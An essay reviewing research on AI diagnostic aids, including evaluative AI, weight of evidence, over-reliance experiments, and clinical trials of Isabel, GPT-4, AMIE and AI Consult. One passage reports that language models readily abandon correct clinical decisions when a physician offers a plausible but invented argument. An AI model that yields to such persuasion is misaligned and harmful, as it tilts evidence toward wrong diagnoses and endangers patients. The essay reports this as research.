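In Miller's alternative, evaluative AI, the person chooses which hypotheses to examine, and the machine gives evidence for and against each one without necessarily recommending any. He compares two friends, both with excellent judgment. Bluster always tells you what to do and then explains why. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and tells you what counts for and against it. When Miller described them in a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster.

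Designers usually try to improve a recommendation by attaching an explanation, so that people can tell when to trust it. Miller argues that this hasn't worked well, because many people don't engage with the explanations. Those who do may become overconfident, even when an explanation contains no useful information.

He also thinks such explanations answer the wrong question. The GP wants to know what is causing the man's pain. If the program prints "infection" and explains how it got there, she has to judge the program's reasoning as well as the patient's illness. The explanation is also one-sided, since it typically gives reasons for the recommended answer and against the others. It won't help her compare embolism with muscle strain if the program recommended neither. And because the program selects what to discuss, she loses control over which possibilities get examined.

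Miller doesn't want to stop experts from using their intuition. He cites Jenny Rudolph's study of trainee anesthesiologists, in which those who fixated on one idea did poorly and those who kept an open mind about everything did little better. The trainees who made the best decisions jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. A GP who suspects an infection could do the same with a program that showed her what an infection doesn't explain.

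But a GP who chooses the hypotheses herself won't ask for the evidence on embolism if it hasn't occurred to her. Miller allows the program to help here. His mock-up of a tool for diagnosing skin lesions highlights three of seven possible diagnoses, and he suggests that a tool could intervene when its assessment strongly conflicts with the user's. To prevent premature closure, the program has to do something like this.

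Miller also acknowledges that evaluative AI suits fairly important decisions that people have time to think about. He adds that it will probably take more effort than a recommendation, and that people may ignore the evidence just as they ignored the explanations. The audience's preference for Prudence therefore doesn't tell us much about what busy doctors would use.

### Putting a number on a piece of evidence

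Weight of evidence is one way to show how strongly a finding counts for or against a diagnosis. It is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio:

weight = log [P(finding | diagnosis) ÷ P(finding | any other diagnosis)]

The upper probability is how often patients with the diagnosis have the finding, and the lower one is how often patients with any of the other candidate diagnoses have it. A positive weight supports the diagnosis, a negative weight counts against it, and zero means the finding makes no difference. With logarithms to base 2, a weight of +1 doubles the odds and a weight of −1 halves them. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication of likelihood ratios into addition, so the GP can see what each finding contributes and add the weights to get a total.

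Suppose that a clot and an infection are the only candidates. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Finding | Patients with a clot who have it | Patients with an infection who have it | Likelihood ratio | Weight for a clot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild fever | 35% | 70% | 0.5 | −1.00 |
| Recent long flight | 12% | 6% | 2 | +1.00 |
| Sore calf | 30% | 10% | 3 | +1.58 |
| All three | | | 3 | +1.58 |

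If the odds of a clot are 1 to 9 before anyone considers these findings, they become 3 to 9 afterwards, which is a 25% chance. The weights for an infection are the same numbers with the signs reversed. With more than two candidates, the program would compare each diagnosis with all the others combined, so the weights would no longer mirror each other.

The total alone can mislead a GP. It favors a clot, but an infection is still three times as likely because it was much more likely to begin with. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards the New XAI* that choosing the hypothesis with the highest total works only if the hypotheses start out equally likely. A program could also show the starting odds, but then it would be showing something close to a final probability, with the risk of fixation that Miller describes.

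Adding the weights also assumes that the findings are independent once we know the diagnosis. A sore calf and a swollen calf often have the same cause, so a program that gives full weight to both will exaggerate the case for a clot. Le and colleagues also propose letting the expert adjust how much each finding counts. For example, a dermatologist could set the weight of dense hair in a skin image to zero if the model has treated it as evidence.

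Weights can also show which questions are worth asking. In the invented figures, 70% of patients with a clot and 90% of those with an infection don't have a sore calf, so its absence has a weight of −0.36. Before the GP asks about the man's legs, the program could show her that the answer will either add 1.58 to the case for a clot or subtract 0.36 from it. This would be more useful to her than a precise summary of findings she already has.

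### A test with house prices

Le and colleagues tested this approach with 302 members of the public. Each person judged whether 12 houses would sell for a low, medium or high price, using six facts such as the house's age and location. An AI had also classified each house. Without telling the participants, the researchers chose the houses so that the AI was wrong about half of them.

One group saw the AI's answer and the weight of evidence for it. A second group saw the same evidence without the answer, so they didn't know which price the evidence referred to. The third group, the hypothesis-driven one, saw the evidence for and against all three prices but not the AI's answer. Over-reliance here means giving the same answer as the AI when it was wrong, and under-reliance means giving a different answer when it was right.

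| What people saw | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer and the evidence for it | 74% | 18% | 0.29 |
| The evidence only | 54% | 41% | 0.30 |
| Evidence on all three prices | 53% | 24% | 0.27 |

The Brier score measures whether people were confident when they were right and unsure when they were wrong. It is the average squared difference between a person's confidence in an answer and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, so lower is better. The hypothesis-driven group scored significantly better than both other groups and took no longer.

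The advantage depends on how often the AI is wrong. Compared with a recommendation, evidence on all three prices reduced over-reliance by about 21 percentage points and raised under-reliance by about 7. If the AI is right in a share *c* of cases, the gain and the loss are equal when 21 × (1 − *c*) = 7 × *c*, so *c* = 75%. With a more accurate AI, people would do better with recommendations if they behaved in the same way, but they might not, since people can learn how reliable an AI is.

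Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommender*, found a similar pattern when they varied the AI's accuracy. They had 140 people sort short news items into three categories, which people did correctly about 80% of the time without help. When the AI was 90% accurate, people did better with its recommendations than with its evidence for and against each category. When it was 65% accurate, people with the evidence scored somewhat higher, though chance could explain the difference. So the case for withholding a recommendation is strongest when the AI is less accurate than the person. That may no longer be true of a strong language model with a complete set of notes, but it could still be true of a model that has only the facts a hurried GP typed in.

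To learn how people used the evidence, Le and colleagues asked 95 others to judge the same houses and explain each choice in writing. On 10 of the 12 houses, people who saw evidence on all three prices were more likely to mention using it than people in the other groups. Some noticed that two prices had about equal support, and then relied on their own knowledge of houses. People who saw evidence without an answer often ignored it, apparently because they couldn't tell what it was evidence for.

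The written answers also showed a serious weakness. For one expensive house, the evidence favored a medium price and counted strongly against a high one, and everyone in the hypothesis-driven group chose medium.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) later compared the two approaches using word puzzles and prepared GPT-4 output that was right 70% of the time. The 290 participants judged whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between people who had recommendations, evidence to explore, both, or no AI. People with only evidence took an average of 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds for people with only a recommendation.

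Recommendations did lower the amount of evidence people needed before they said a theme was present, even when people could also explore other interpretations. People who explored evidence without a recommendation had about the same threshold as those with no AI. Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias, but it wasn't necessarily harmful. People with no AI were very reluctant to say a theme was present, so the lower threshold was closer to neutral. In the chest-pain case, a GP who needs less evidence before she suspects a clot might be a safer doctor.

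### Pilots and trauma teams

Neither the house task nor the word puzzles required expertise, so the pilots are a better guide to how professionals behave. Zhang and colleagues divided them into four groups of eight. The first group had a plain table of facts about nearby airports. The second had the table plus AI recommendations once an emergency began. The third had no recommendations but saw colored highlights marking possible problems at each airport, both in normal flight and during the emergency. The fourth had the highlights in normal flight and recommendations in the emergency.

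In the most revealing scenario, Hamburg airport closed about an hour before landing. The AI favored Hanover, an obvious alternative, but did not account for the other planes that would be heading there. The researchers had told the pilots that the AI considered only what was in the table. They counted pilots who chose Hanover without thinking about traffic as overreliant.

| What pilots had | Chose Hanover without considering traffic |
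|---|---|
| Plain table | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Highlights | 4 of 8 |
| Highlights, then recommendations | 3 of 8 |

Only the difference between the plain table and the recommendations was statistically significant, and the other figures are very uncertain because each group had only eight pilots. But the highlights influenced some pilots. The system marked slightly wet runways at Berlin in red, and several pilots found this hard to ignore even though they considered the runways safe. One who leaned toward Hanover said red "doesn't look so good".

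When Zhang and colleagues interviewed the pilots, 30 of the 32 said the main benefit was having so much information in one place. Pilots currently collect it from several sources. A diagnostic tool could provide the same benefit without any AI opinion, by gathering the patient's history, medicines and test results on one screen.

*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a study of trauma care, was more favorable to recommendations. In it, 35 surgeons, physicians and other practitioners decided under time pressure whether simulated injured children needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. They worked with no AI, with a running summary of the patient's information, or with the summary followed by a recommendation that was wrong a quarter of the time. The odds of a correct decision were 1.80 times as high with the summary and recommendation as with no AI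 (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). With the summary alone, they were 1.26 times as high (0.79 to 1.98), a difference that could be due to chance.

The direct comparison between the two kinds of help was also inconclusive, and the recommendation can't easily explain all of the gain. In about a third of decisions, participants had moved on before it appeared. Answers they settled on while the case was still unfolding were 64% correct in the recommendation condition and 55% correct with the summary alone, although the displays were identical up to then. Some of that gap could exist because participants later corrected wrong answers, which removed those answers from the count. Participants switched from a wrong answer to a right one 15 times after seeing a correct recommendation, and switched to a wrong answer twice after seeing an incorrect one.

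Neither study tested quite what Miller proposed, since the pilots' highlights mostly marked drawbacks and the trauma summary didn't sort evidence by hypothesis. *Visual Evaluative AI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) describes a skin cancer tool that comes closer to the proposal. The user uploads an image and picks one of seven diagnoses, and the tool shows which features of the image count for and against that diagnosis. The researchers found that the tool classified images about as well as ordinary image-recognition models, but they didn't test it with dermatologists.

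### An AI that argues or asks questions

An AI could also argue against whatever the person thinks. Ma and colleagues tried this in their news experiment. After each person chose a category, the AI highlighted words that counted against it and suggested another category. It did this even when its own choice matched the person's.

People did worse with the devil's advocate than with recommendations when the AI was 90% accurate, and worse than with evidence for and against every category when it was 65% accurate. It reduced over-reliance on the less accurate AI, but it also led people to miss more of that AI's correct answers. A devil's advocate that objects every time doesn't warn people of a mistake, because it objects just as often when they are right. The GP would have to judge each argument on its content, and she would probably stop reading them after a week of objections to obvious infections.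 Miller's suggestion that the machine intervene only when it strongly disagrees would avoid this, but it depends on the machine having detected the clot.

An AI that argues may be more useful to groups. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) says that people who have to play devil's advocate often argue weakly for views they don't hold. It describes an earlier experiment in which a language model played devil's advocate while groups predicted risk, and improved their decisions under some conditions.

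There is less evidence about AI that asks questions. *Amplifying Minority Voices* (2025) cites a study called *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, whose subtitle reports that people judged logic more accurately when an AI framed its explanations as questions than when it gave causal explanations. But judging a written argument is different from finding a fact that nobody has collected. For the GP, much depends on which question the AI asks. "What else could this be?" requires her to think of the clot herself, while "Has he traveled recently, and are his legs sore?" gives her a way to find it without naming a diagnosis. The Spanish family physicians' copilot showed both a list and questions of the second kind, so its trial can't separate their effects.

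### The intelligence analysts' matrix

Intelligence agencies have long set out the evidence for and against each hypothesis on paper. In the analysis of competing hypotheses, an analyst draws a grid with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence. She rates how well each piece fits each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent). She then adds up only the negative ratings and favors the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. She also removes evidence that fits every hypothesis equally well.

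Ignoring the positive ratings can produce odd results. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) gives the example of a hypothesis that fits four pieces of evidence very well but conflicts strongly with a fifth. It scores −2 and ranks below a hypothesis that scores −1 because it is nearly neutral on the first four pieces and conflicts mildly with the fifth. The method also has no step for considering how likely each hypothesis was to begin with.

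Mandel and colleagues randomly assigned 50 British analysts either to train in the method and use it or to work however they liked. The analysts estimated the probability that a captured man belonged to each of four fictional tribes, given the size of each tribe and how common 12 characteristics were in it. On average, the estimates of those using the matrix were off by 26 percentage points, compared with 21 for the others, a difference that chance could explain. Each analyst's four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but they averaged 177% in the group using the matrix and 154% in the other group.

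The matrix did help analysts recognize which characteristics were informative. Their usefulness ratings had an average correlation of 0.68 with a statistical measure, against 0.17 in the other group, but this didn't make their final estimates more accurate. The researchers reduced the error by 61% with simple arithmetic, rescaling each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and averaging them across all 50 people.

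In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) examined the same analysts' written work. Only 3 of the 25 who used the matrix took account of the sizes of the tribes, compared with 13 of the 25 who didn't. Most matrix users also failed to follow the method fully, and only five relied solely on evidence inconsistent with the hypotheses, as it requires. The experiment therefore tested how well the method works when newly trained analysts apply it, which is probably what an agency most needs to know.

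The experiment didn't test whether the matrix widens people's hypotheses, because the instructions named all four tribes and everyone in the comparison group considered them all. The evidence was also unusually clean. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) notes that earlier evaluations used numerical evidence that participants could assume was accurate, which real analysts rarely have.

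Tests of whether the matrix reduces bias have had mixed results. In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, a study of only 24 people, participants' existing beliefs significantly affected how they assessed new evidence. Dhami and colleagues report that the matrix reduced this bias in this study only among participants with no experience of analysis. Those with experience were less biased to begin with.

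A program that calculates weights of evidence could fill in a similar grid while keeping the supporting evidence and the starting odds, which would fix the arithmetic. But the analysts' results suggest another problem, because people can judge each piece of evidence well and still combine the pieces badly.

### Whether evidence steers people too

A designer who chooses which evidence to show may steer people as surely as one who names an answer. The house-price experiment gives some support to this objection. People who saw evidence on all three prices gave the AI's wrong answer 53% of the time without seeing that answer. Some would have made the same mistakes unaided, and we can't tell how many because the experiment had no group without AI. But the unanimous error about the expensive house is hard to explain unless the evidence misled people, and the red highlights misled the pilots in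 a similar way. Evidence may even be harder to resist than advice, because people feel they have reached the conclusion themselves.

Miller can reply that evidence for every option at least gives people something to argue with. In Le's study, participants who saw such evidence copied the AI's mistakes much less often than those who saw its recommendation, and some recognized when the evidence was evenly balanced. A GP can also check a claim about a patient's calf by looking at it, but she can't check "embolism, 14%" that way. It's true that no display is neutral, but the house-price results suggest that some steer people more than others.

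Language models make the problem harder, because a model that repeats a doctor's diagnoses may also tilt the evidence toward them. *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) tested how easily models abandon a correct decision when presented with a physician's plausible but invented argument for a wrong one. Its title gives the conclusion. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports in its title that such influence can help or harm.

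The program should prepare the evidence on every diagnosis, like the list, before it receives the GP's preferred diagnosis. It should assess each diagnosis against the same findings, in the same order, including findings that nobody has checked yet. It shouldn't be required to give equal numbers of points for and against, since a model that has to produce three objections to an obvious infection will produce bad objections. The GP also needs to be able to correct a finding or add a missing one, and then see how the evidence changes for every diagnosis.

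## Whether the gains survive in clinics

Unlike the GP who saw the man with chest pain, a doctor working through a written case has no other patients waiting and has agreed to read whatever the program shows her. A tool that does well on written cases can therefore fail in a clinic, however good its list is, because a busy doctor may never open it.

### Getting doctors to open the list

Ramnarayan, Winrow and colleagues (2006), in *Diagnostic omission errors in acute paediatric practice*, studied how junior doctors in four British children's units used Isabel over five months. The doctors could consult it whenever they were unsure of a diagnosis. The units saw 6,903 eligible children, and the doctors tried to open Isabel 595 times (8.6%), but slow connections, missing passwords and a shortage of computers often got in the way. They described a patient to the program 177 times (2.6%) and finished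 the consultation 125 times (1.8%). Later writers have summed this up as use about 2% of the time, which understates the doctors' interest, although some of the 595 attempts may have been repeated tries for the same child.

The study's design caused part of the trouble. Doctors using its version of Isabel had to type in their own diagnoses, tests and treatments before seeing any suggestions, and many found this cumbersome. Busy doctors may not open a tool that requires them to record their own view first.

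When the doctors did use Isabel, the average number of diagnoses on their lists rose from 2.2 to 3.2, while the number of tests rose only from 2.7 to 2.9. They spent a median of 98 seconds on the suggestions. A panel of senior pediatricians decided which diagnoses a safe assessment of each child had to include. Of the 104 assessments they could check, 45.2% fell short before the doctor used Isabel and 32.7% afterwards. The study had no comparison group, but every diagnosis the doctors added had been on Isabel's list, so a second look alone is unlikely to explain the gain.

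The extra possibilities added the child's final diagnosis to the doctor's list in only 3 of the 104 cases. At that rate, the 177 uses would have helped about five of the 6,903 children in this way, and 595 successful attempts would have helped about 17.

Doctors were also poor judges of when Isabel helped. Their ratings of its usefulness had a correlation of only 0.28 with the improvement in their lists. A tool that doctors open only when they feel unsure will miss cases that look easy, like the man with chest pain. Before measuring accuracy, a designer should put the tool on a clinic's own computers for a few weeks, count how often doctors try to open it, and find out where they give up.

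### Actors in a consulting room

In *Diagnostic accuracy of GPs when using an early-intervention decision support system*, Kostopoulou, Porat and colleagues (2017) built a list of possible diagnoses into the record system that the GPs already used, so they didn't have to open anything to see it. As soon as a GP entered the reason for the visit, such as chest pain, the screen showed 16 to 22 diagnoses, grouped as common, uncommon or rare. As the GP entered findings, diagnoses that matched more of them moved up within their group, but the tool did not recommend any diagnosis.

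Each of 34 GPs used the ordinary record system while seeing six actors and, on a later day, used the list while seeing six others. The GPs had to ask the questions and request the examinations themselves. They got 49.5% of the diagnoses right without the list and 58.3% with it (odds ratio 1.41, 95% confidence interval 1.13 to 1.77). They also chose appropriate treatment or referral in 59% of consultations without the list and 66% with it. The average consultation lasted 13.7 minutes without the list and 14.4 with it, and GPs ordered 2.5 tests without it and 2.8 with it. Chance could explain the differences in consultation length and tests ordered.

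The list also led the GPs to record more coded symptoms and signs, about 12 per patient compared with fewer than two without it, partly because the tool needed these entries to update the list. Without the list, most GPs wrote their notes after the consultation, when people tend to remember the findings that fit their conclusion. Fuller notes would give more information to any AI that reads them.

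The GPs always used the list on the second day, so practice may have helped them. Kostopoulou and colleagues found no significant trend in accuracy from the first patient to the last within each day. But they estimated that the odds of a correct diagnosis rose by 10% with each patient on the first day and 13% on the second. If a 10% rise were real and carried over between days, six patients' worth of practice would multiply the odds by about 1.8, which is more than the gain seen with the list.

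Two GPs and two commercial programs had supplied the diagnoses for the lists, and a third GP had checked them. Nine participants said they wouldn't expect so many serious or urgent cases in one session, and a GP who expects serious illness may look harder for it. A designer running a simulation like this should use the program's unedited lists, include many patients with minor illnesses, and vary which session comes first.

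### Isabel in four emergency departments

*Diagnoses supported by a computerised diagnostic decision support system versus conventional diagnoses* (Hautz, Marcin and colleagues, 2025) reports the most thorough test of a differential-diagnosis generator on real patients. Between June 2022 and June 2023, the DDX-BRO trial (for "differential diagnosis broadening") enrolled 1,204 adults who came to four Swiss emergency departments with abdominal pain, fever of unknown origin, fainting, or vague complaints such as weakness and dizziness. Many diseases cause these symptoms, and doctors have less of a set routine for investigating them than for chest pain, so a list of possible diagnoses had a good chance of helping.

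Each department alternated between periods with Isabel and periods of usual care, in one of two randomly assigned sequences. In the Isabel periods, a resident physician took the patient's history, did the examination, typed in the signs and symptoms, and received a list of possible diagnoses. According to the trial's protocol, *Effects of a computerised diagnostic decision support tool on diagnostic quality*, using Isabel takes less than a minute. Nurses reminded the physicians to use it, at least twice if necessary. Physicians skipped Isabel for only 40 of the 559 patients in those periods, so the trial largely avoided the problem of physicians not using the tool, which had undermined the 2006 study.

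About two weeks later, staff who didn't know each patient's group looked for signs that the diagnosis might have gone wrong. They counted a patient as having a risk of poor diagnostic quality if the patient had died, moved unexpectedly from a ward to intensive care within the first 24 hours, needed unscheduled medical care, or received a different diagnosis.

| Outcome | With Isabel | Usual care | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
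|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of poor diagnostic quality | 18% | 18% | 0.96 (0.71 to 1.30) |
| Different diagnosis at follow-up | 7% | 9% | 0.73 (0.47 to 1.13) |
| Unscheduled care within 3 days | 5% | 4% | 1.23 (0.72 to 2.09) |
| Unscheduled care within 7 days | 10% | 7% | 1.60 (1.05 to 2.45) |
| Unscheduled care within 14 days | 12% | 11% | 1.21 (0.84 to 1.74) |
| No alternative recorded beside the discharge diagnosis | 79% | 78% | not calculated |

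The main result rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. If the risk is 18% with usual care, the confidence interval for the risk with Isabel runs from about 14% to about 23%. Hautz and colleagues planned the trial to detect a drop of five percentage points, a figure they took from the before-and-after studies that Riches and colleagues pooled.

Isabel's makers intend it to help doctors consider more diagnoses, but the discharge records show no such effect. Nearly four in five patients left with only one recorded diagnosis, whether or not their physician had used Isabel. Only 2% in each group had three or more alternatives recorded. This is a crude measure, since a physician may think of a clot, rule it out and leave it off the record. But considering more diseases should lead to some extra tests, and physicians with Isabel didn't order detectably more scans, X-rays or blood tests.

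Two of the other results were statistically significant, one unfavorable to Isabel and one favorable. Patients in the Isabel group were more likely to need unscheduled care within seven days. Women in that group were less likely to have their diagnosis change (7% against 13%), but men showed no such benefit. Hautz and colleagues suggest that women more often have vague symptoms that are hard to diagnose. But the paper reports statistical tests of about 15 secondary outcomes and comparisons between the sexes. With 18 independent tests of a useless tool, the chance of at least one significant result would be 1 − 0.95¹⁸, or 60%. The tests here weren't independent, so that figure is only a guide, but neither result is a good reason to adopt Isabel or to worry that it does harm.

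### Why a required list changed so little

Hautz and colleagues argue that written cases exaggerate the value of these programs because readers can make only reasoning mistakes. In an emergency department, physicians also fail to collect facts, look after several patients at once and get interrupted. This is surely part of the explanation. But an early list is supposed to help a doctor collect facts, and in DDX-BRO the list came after the history and examination. Hautz and colleagues count this as early and cite the trial by Sibbald and colleagues in favor of early use, though the final lists in that trial were better when people used Isabel late. The GPs in the 2017 simulation saw their list before asking any questions. A Swiss resident who read "pulmonary embolism" would have had to go back to the patient to ask about his calf. DDX-BRO is therefore good evidence about a list shown after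 the questioning, but little evidence about one shown before it.

The second explanation is that a consultant discussed every patient with the resident before the patient left. Two doctors diagnose more accurately than one, so the consultants may have caught the omissions that Isabel would have caught. A GP who works alone has no consultant to consult and could gain more. Still, 9% of patients in the usual-care group later received a different diagnosis, so the consultants had left some room for improvement.

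Hautz and colleagues also wonder whether a tool that explained its suggestions, or discussed them with the physician, would have done better. The trial provides no evidence on this, but Miller points out that explanations have a poor record elsewhere.

Hautz and colleagues recorded everything that went into and came out of Isabel, but they left for a separate report how often its lists contained the right diagnosis. They had chosen Isabel because this coverage was high in earlier studies, but it was much lower for the hospital patients of Harada and colleagues. Coverage also depends on what a doctor types in. *Cracking the code*, which compared Isabel with case conferences for patients who might have rare diseases, concluded that it can help clinicians who filter the information they enter. Low coverage in Switzerland would mean the problem was the lists or what the physicians typed, while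 high coverage would mean the physicians saw the right diagnosis and passed over it, so a better list-maker wouldn't have helped them.

### Language models on written cases

Research on language models as diagnostic aids had a similarly disappointing start. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases, adapted from the 105 in the older comparison of four diagnostic programs. Half of the physicians could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. Their median score on a detailed marking scheme was 76%, against 74% for the others, a difference that chance could easily explain (confidence interval −4 to 8 points after adjustment). GPT-4 alone scored 92% when the researchers gave it the cases with a carefully prepared prompt.

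The chatbot in this trial offered alternatives or an answer depending on what the physician asked for. Fourteen of the 50 physicians had used such a model at most once, and nobody taught them how. Both groups had to write down three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, so the comparison group was already doing a form of structured reflection. The trial shows that access to a strong model isn't enough to produce a gain. Everett and colleagues later obtained one on written cases, but they had given GPT-4 set instructions.

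In a newer trial, physicians who had AI help diagnosed cases faster but no more accurately. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease* (2026) describes how Johannes Knitza and colleagues tested Prof. Valmed, a language model that European regulators have cleared for medical use. They recruited 82 physicians in Germany and Norway, about a quarter of them rheumatologists, to diagnose three written cases. For each case, the physicians could name up to three diagnoses and had to rate how likely each was. Those with Prof. Valmed took an average of 94 seconds per case, while those without it took 206. Their first diagnosis was right 33.3% of the time, compared with 35.0% for the physicians without it.

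Prof. Valmed can produce several ranked candidates, which may have widened the physicians' lists. Physicians included the right disease among their three diagnoses 49.2% of the time with the tool and 39.2% without it, but this difference could be due to chance. With only three cases, all of these percentages depend heavily on which cases the researchers picked. Physicians with the tool were 57% confident on average in answers that were right a third of the time. Saving nearly two minutes per patient would matter a great deal in a clinic, but only if physicians spent less time looking things up, not less time thinking.

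### An AI that interviews the patient first

Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested a version of AMIE, Google's diagnostic model, in a primary care clinic in Boston. AMIE interviewed 100 patients by text message on a computer, up to five days before an urgent appointment, while a physician watched for anything dangerous. It then told each patient which diagnoses to discuss with the doctor, who received the transcript and a summary listing those diagnoses. AMIE therefore offered alternatives before the doctor had asked anything. It also collected facts, which Isabel can't do. If it had interviewed the man with chest pain, it might have asked about travel and his legs, and the GP would then have read about the flight and the calf before seeing him.

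Of the 100 patients, 98 went on to their appointments. For 90% of them, AMIE's list included the final diagnosis or something very close to it. Its first three suggestions did so for 75%, and its first suggestion for 56%. This is impressive coverage for real patients, but it may overstate AMIE's accuracy. For 52 of the 98, the final diagnosis was based on clinicians' judgment without a confirming diagnostic test, and the doctor may have read AMIE's list before forming that judgment.

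A designer can avoid this problem with a silent run, in which the program makes a list for every real patient but nobody sees it until the doctor has recorded a diagnosis. This should come before any trial that shows doctors the list, because it measures coverage on the notes doctors actually write, at no risk to patients.

The study had no comparison group, so we can't determine from it whether AMIE changed anyone's diagnosis. In 16 of the 60 surveys doctors returned about their visits, they said they hadn't had a chance to look at AMIE's transcript or summary. Brodeur and colleagues also excluded two patients during the interview because the patients wanted to talk about something other than the recorded reason for their visit. A list based on that reason would have addressed the wrong complaint.

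### An AI that checks the notes

Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult that checks a clinician's notes as she writes them. It shows a green light if it finds no problem, yellow for a minor one and red for a serious one, with advice on what to change. It doesn't routinely list diagnoses. Miller suggested that a machine might similarly flag a problem and recommend a correction when its assessment differs strongly from its user's. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) reports that Penda's clinicians made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool. Every clinician who answered a survey said it had improved their care.

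*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) then tested a nearly identical tool in a randomized trial at 16 Penda clinics. The trial assigned 103 clinical officers, who have three years of training, to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients. The tool used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model since surpassed by newer ones. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. Failure included coming back with the same symptoms, needing emergency care, and harm from a missed diagnosis. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with the tool (0.55 to 1.08). The raw and adjusted figures point in opposite directions, and neither is evidence of a reliable difference.

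The clinicians' records did improve. A panel of family physicians reviewed 2,000 of them, and the odds of a better rating for the recorded diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with the tool (1.28 to 2.36). But clinicians could copy the tool's suggestions into the record, so the better records may not reflect a better understanding of the patient.

The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered the advice at least mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of them. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%, and the panel judged their response unjustified 72% of the time. Clinicians therefore left much good advice unused, but they did act on some of it. One clinician, Njeri, told Michigan Public (2026) that AI Consult had prompted her to refer an infant whose illness she "would have missed on any other day", and a specialist confirmed the diagnosis.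 A tool can produce several such successes without visibly changing a 2% failure rate.

### When the reviewers haven't met the patient

A trial in Nigeria suggests that better records may be misleading evidence. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) worked with 21 community health workers at two clinics in Kano. Each health worker examined a patient, wrote down a diagnosis and a plan, received comments from a language model, and revised the plan. The model recommended nearly four changes per patient, so its comments were closer to recommendations than to a list of possibilities. A physician then examined and treated the same patient without seeing the health worker's plan or the model's comments, and later graded both versions of the plan without being told which was which.

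In response to the model's advice, the health workers changed the diagnosis for 41% of the 660 patients and the prescription for 54%. They reported that the model had helped them give better care in 95% of cases. But the physicians who had examined the patients saw almost no improvement. They found a diagnosis missing from 43% of the original plans, and the revised plans were no better. They found at least one error of any kind in 64% of the original plans and about 63% of the revised ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

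Abaluck and colleagues also gave the notes for 59 of the patients to senior doctors who had never met them. These reviewers found errors in 63% of the original plans, and the rate was 16 percentage points lower for the revised plans. The physicians who had examined the same patients found a drop of only four points, which was not statistically significant. The reviewers may have been right, since they had more training and the disagreement was mostly about patients with high blood pressure, whose long-term risks the reviewers may have taken more seriously. But a designer who relied on the reviewers alone would have concluded that the tool worked.

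Blood and urine tests provided a third source of evidence. The model's advice led the health workers to add 27 tests for anemia and 15 for urinary infection, and one of each was positive. It also led them to drop 31 malaria tests, of which 30 would have been negative and one positive.

The trial also provides the most direct evidence on why the advice helped so little. About half of the recommendations would have brought the health worker's plan closer to the physician's, and about a third would have moved it further away. Health workers barely distinguished between the two, following roughly 37% of the helpful recommendations and 34% of the unhelpful ones.

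To test whether missing facts caused the bad advice, Abaluck and colleagues gave the model the health worker's plan together with the physician's description of the patient's symptoms and signs, and asked for new comments. The advice on laboratory tests improved somewhat, but the model still made more than one recommendation per patient that pointed away from the physician's plan. Missing facts therefore explain only part of the problem, unless the physicians' notes were incomplete too. A newer model would probably give bad advice less often, but someone would still have to examine the patient and recognize which advice to ignore.

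### How large a trial has to be

Gains also shrink because a tool helps only if several steps in a row succeed. Suppose, using invented figures that are not especially pessimistic, that 100 of a clinic's next 1,000 patients would get a wrong diagnosis. Their doctors look at the program's list for 50 of them, the list includes the right disease for 30 of those, and the doctors adopt it for 10. If an earlier diagnosis changes the next two weeks for one in five of those 10, two of the 1,000 patients are visibly better off.

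A standard formula gives the approximate number of patients that a trial needs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂:

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

If 2.0% of patients do badly without the tool and 1.8% with it, *n* is about 73,000, or 146,000 patients in all. Agweyu and colleagues similarly reported that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare events such as deaths and hospital stays. They had designed their own trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, which was far too large an effect to expect.

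A trial can be much smaller if it measures an earlier step. In the invented clinic, the tool reduces wrong diagnoses from 10% to 9%, which takes about 13,500 patients per group to detect. If the designer enrolls only patients with puzzling symptoms, 30% of whom would get a wrong diagnosis without the tool, the same proportional improvement lowers the rate to 27%, and about 3,500 patients per group are enough. All of these sample sizes rise if patients who see the same doctor tend to have similar results, as they usually do.

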